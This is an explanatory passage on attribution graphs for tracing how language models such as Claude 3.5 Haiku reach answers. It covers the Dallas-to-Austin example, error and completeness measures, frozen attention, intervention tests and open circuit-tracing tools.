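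Reading the graph also takes time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Testing that understanding can take longer. The method is therefore practical for selected prompts, but not for routinely explaining every answer a model gives.

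### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answers "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph helps to distinguish these two possibilities.

The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then group features with similar roles, because several may respond to Texas in slightly different contexts. In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" group activates "Texas", and the word "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so it provides evidence of both reasoning in steps and a more direct association.

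The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues test it on Claude itself. They push each group's activity below zero and measure what changes. Suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas" but hardly affects the features that promote capitals, and the model names the capitals of other states instead. Suppressing the features that promote capitals makes the model give answers that aren't capitals.

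Finally, they test whether the state is an intermediate step. They build a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identify its "California" features. When they suppress the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activate the "California" features, the model answers "Sacramento".

The swap is stronger evidence than a connected path because it changes the middle of the supposed route, which should produce a specific new answer. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came through "Texas" rather than the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues also relied on judgment to choose the labels and groups, although they did so before measuring the effects of the interventions.

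### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present only successful cases, and even in those cases the graphs describe a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Transcoder features reproduce the model imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues tested a transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, using prompts for which the model correctly predicted the next token with less than 80% confidence. When they replaced the feed-forward networks with the transcoder and didn't correct its errors, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. Adding the errors back as nodes makes the outputs match exactly on the prompt being explained, but nobody can interpret those nodes.

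Two scores measure how much the errors matter:

- Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. In the graph for one example prompt, it was 0.80.
- The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from the output all the way back to the input tokens. In the same graph, it was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence couldn't be traced that far.

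Pruning lowers completeness because the removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness of 0.87, the default of 55 gave 0.70, and 27 gave 0.58. For another prompt, which used scrambled spelling to request malicious software, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal.

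Cross-layer features also shorten paths. In one example, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders gave a path with seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version combined them into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it hides steps if the original model repeatedly strengthens the signal.

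The graphs normally include only active features, so they can also miss evidence that affects the output by keeping a feature inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that some features make Claude decline to answer, and that features for a familiar name can suppress them. To find out why the model answered, they had to compare prompts in pairs, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focus on features active in at least one of the two.

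### Frozen attention

Because the attention weights are held constant, the graphs don't explain why the model moved information between tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" preceded it, which is the interesting part of the computation. Similarly, when Claude answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph may lead back to the letter B without explaining how the model identified that option as correct.

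An attention score depends on both the token that receives information and the token that sends it, so explaining it means considering pairs of features. With 235 active features at each of two positions, there are about 55,000 pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns through these interactions and add the results to attribution graphs. Without this addition, the graphs leave attention patterns unexplained, as does LRP with fixed attention weights, but it complicates an already large graph.

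### Do interventions confirm the paths?

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly by switching off features and measuring the effect on later ones. Across 20 prompts, the influence between two features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graphs are therefore useful for deciding what to test but leave many individual effects uncertain.

Longer paths are less reliable. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially over later layers. A path with several steps therefore has to be tested as a whole, even if each edge looks convincing.

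Some confirmations are also weaker than they seem. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C. In these experiments, Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed and held the feed-forward outputs at set values over a range of layers, so the direct effect of A on B is almost guaranteed to match the graph. The later effect on C, or on the model's answer, is much better evidence.

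Setting a group of features to zero often doesn't change the model's answer, so experimenters frequently set their values well below zero. They also tend to choose the range of layers that produces the largest effect. These experiments can show that a mechanism exists and works in the predicted direction, but they don't measure how strong it usually is.

### Open tools and long outputs

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that lets other researchers build attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. The library computes the graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user set features to chosen values to test a path. It still needs a transcoder trained for the model. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the interactive graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind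 and EleutherAI.

Automatic labelling could reduce the hours of manual work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tests this on short factual prompts with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The method doesn't yet model how attention directs information, and the paper doesn't claim that it works on larger models or long chains of reasoning.

Long answers are hard to trace because each attribution graph explains only one output token. A 10,000-token answer would need 10,000 graphs, and reading them at an hour each would take about five working years. The later graphs would also be much larger. At 235 features per token, a complete graph for a 10,000-token text would need more than two million backward passes, though a user could reduce this number by following only the most influential features.

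Edge attribution handles long outputs more easily by combining their tokens. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) applies EAP-IG to reasoning models and averages each edge's score over the output positions it studies. The average can identify attention heads that matter across a chain of reasoning, but it doesn't show which step used a head or how information from one step reached the next.
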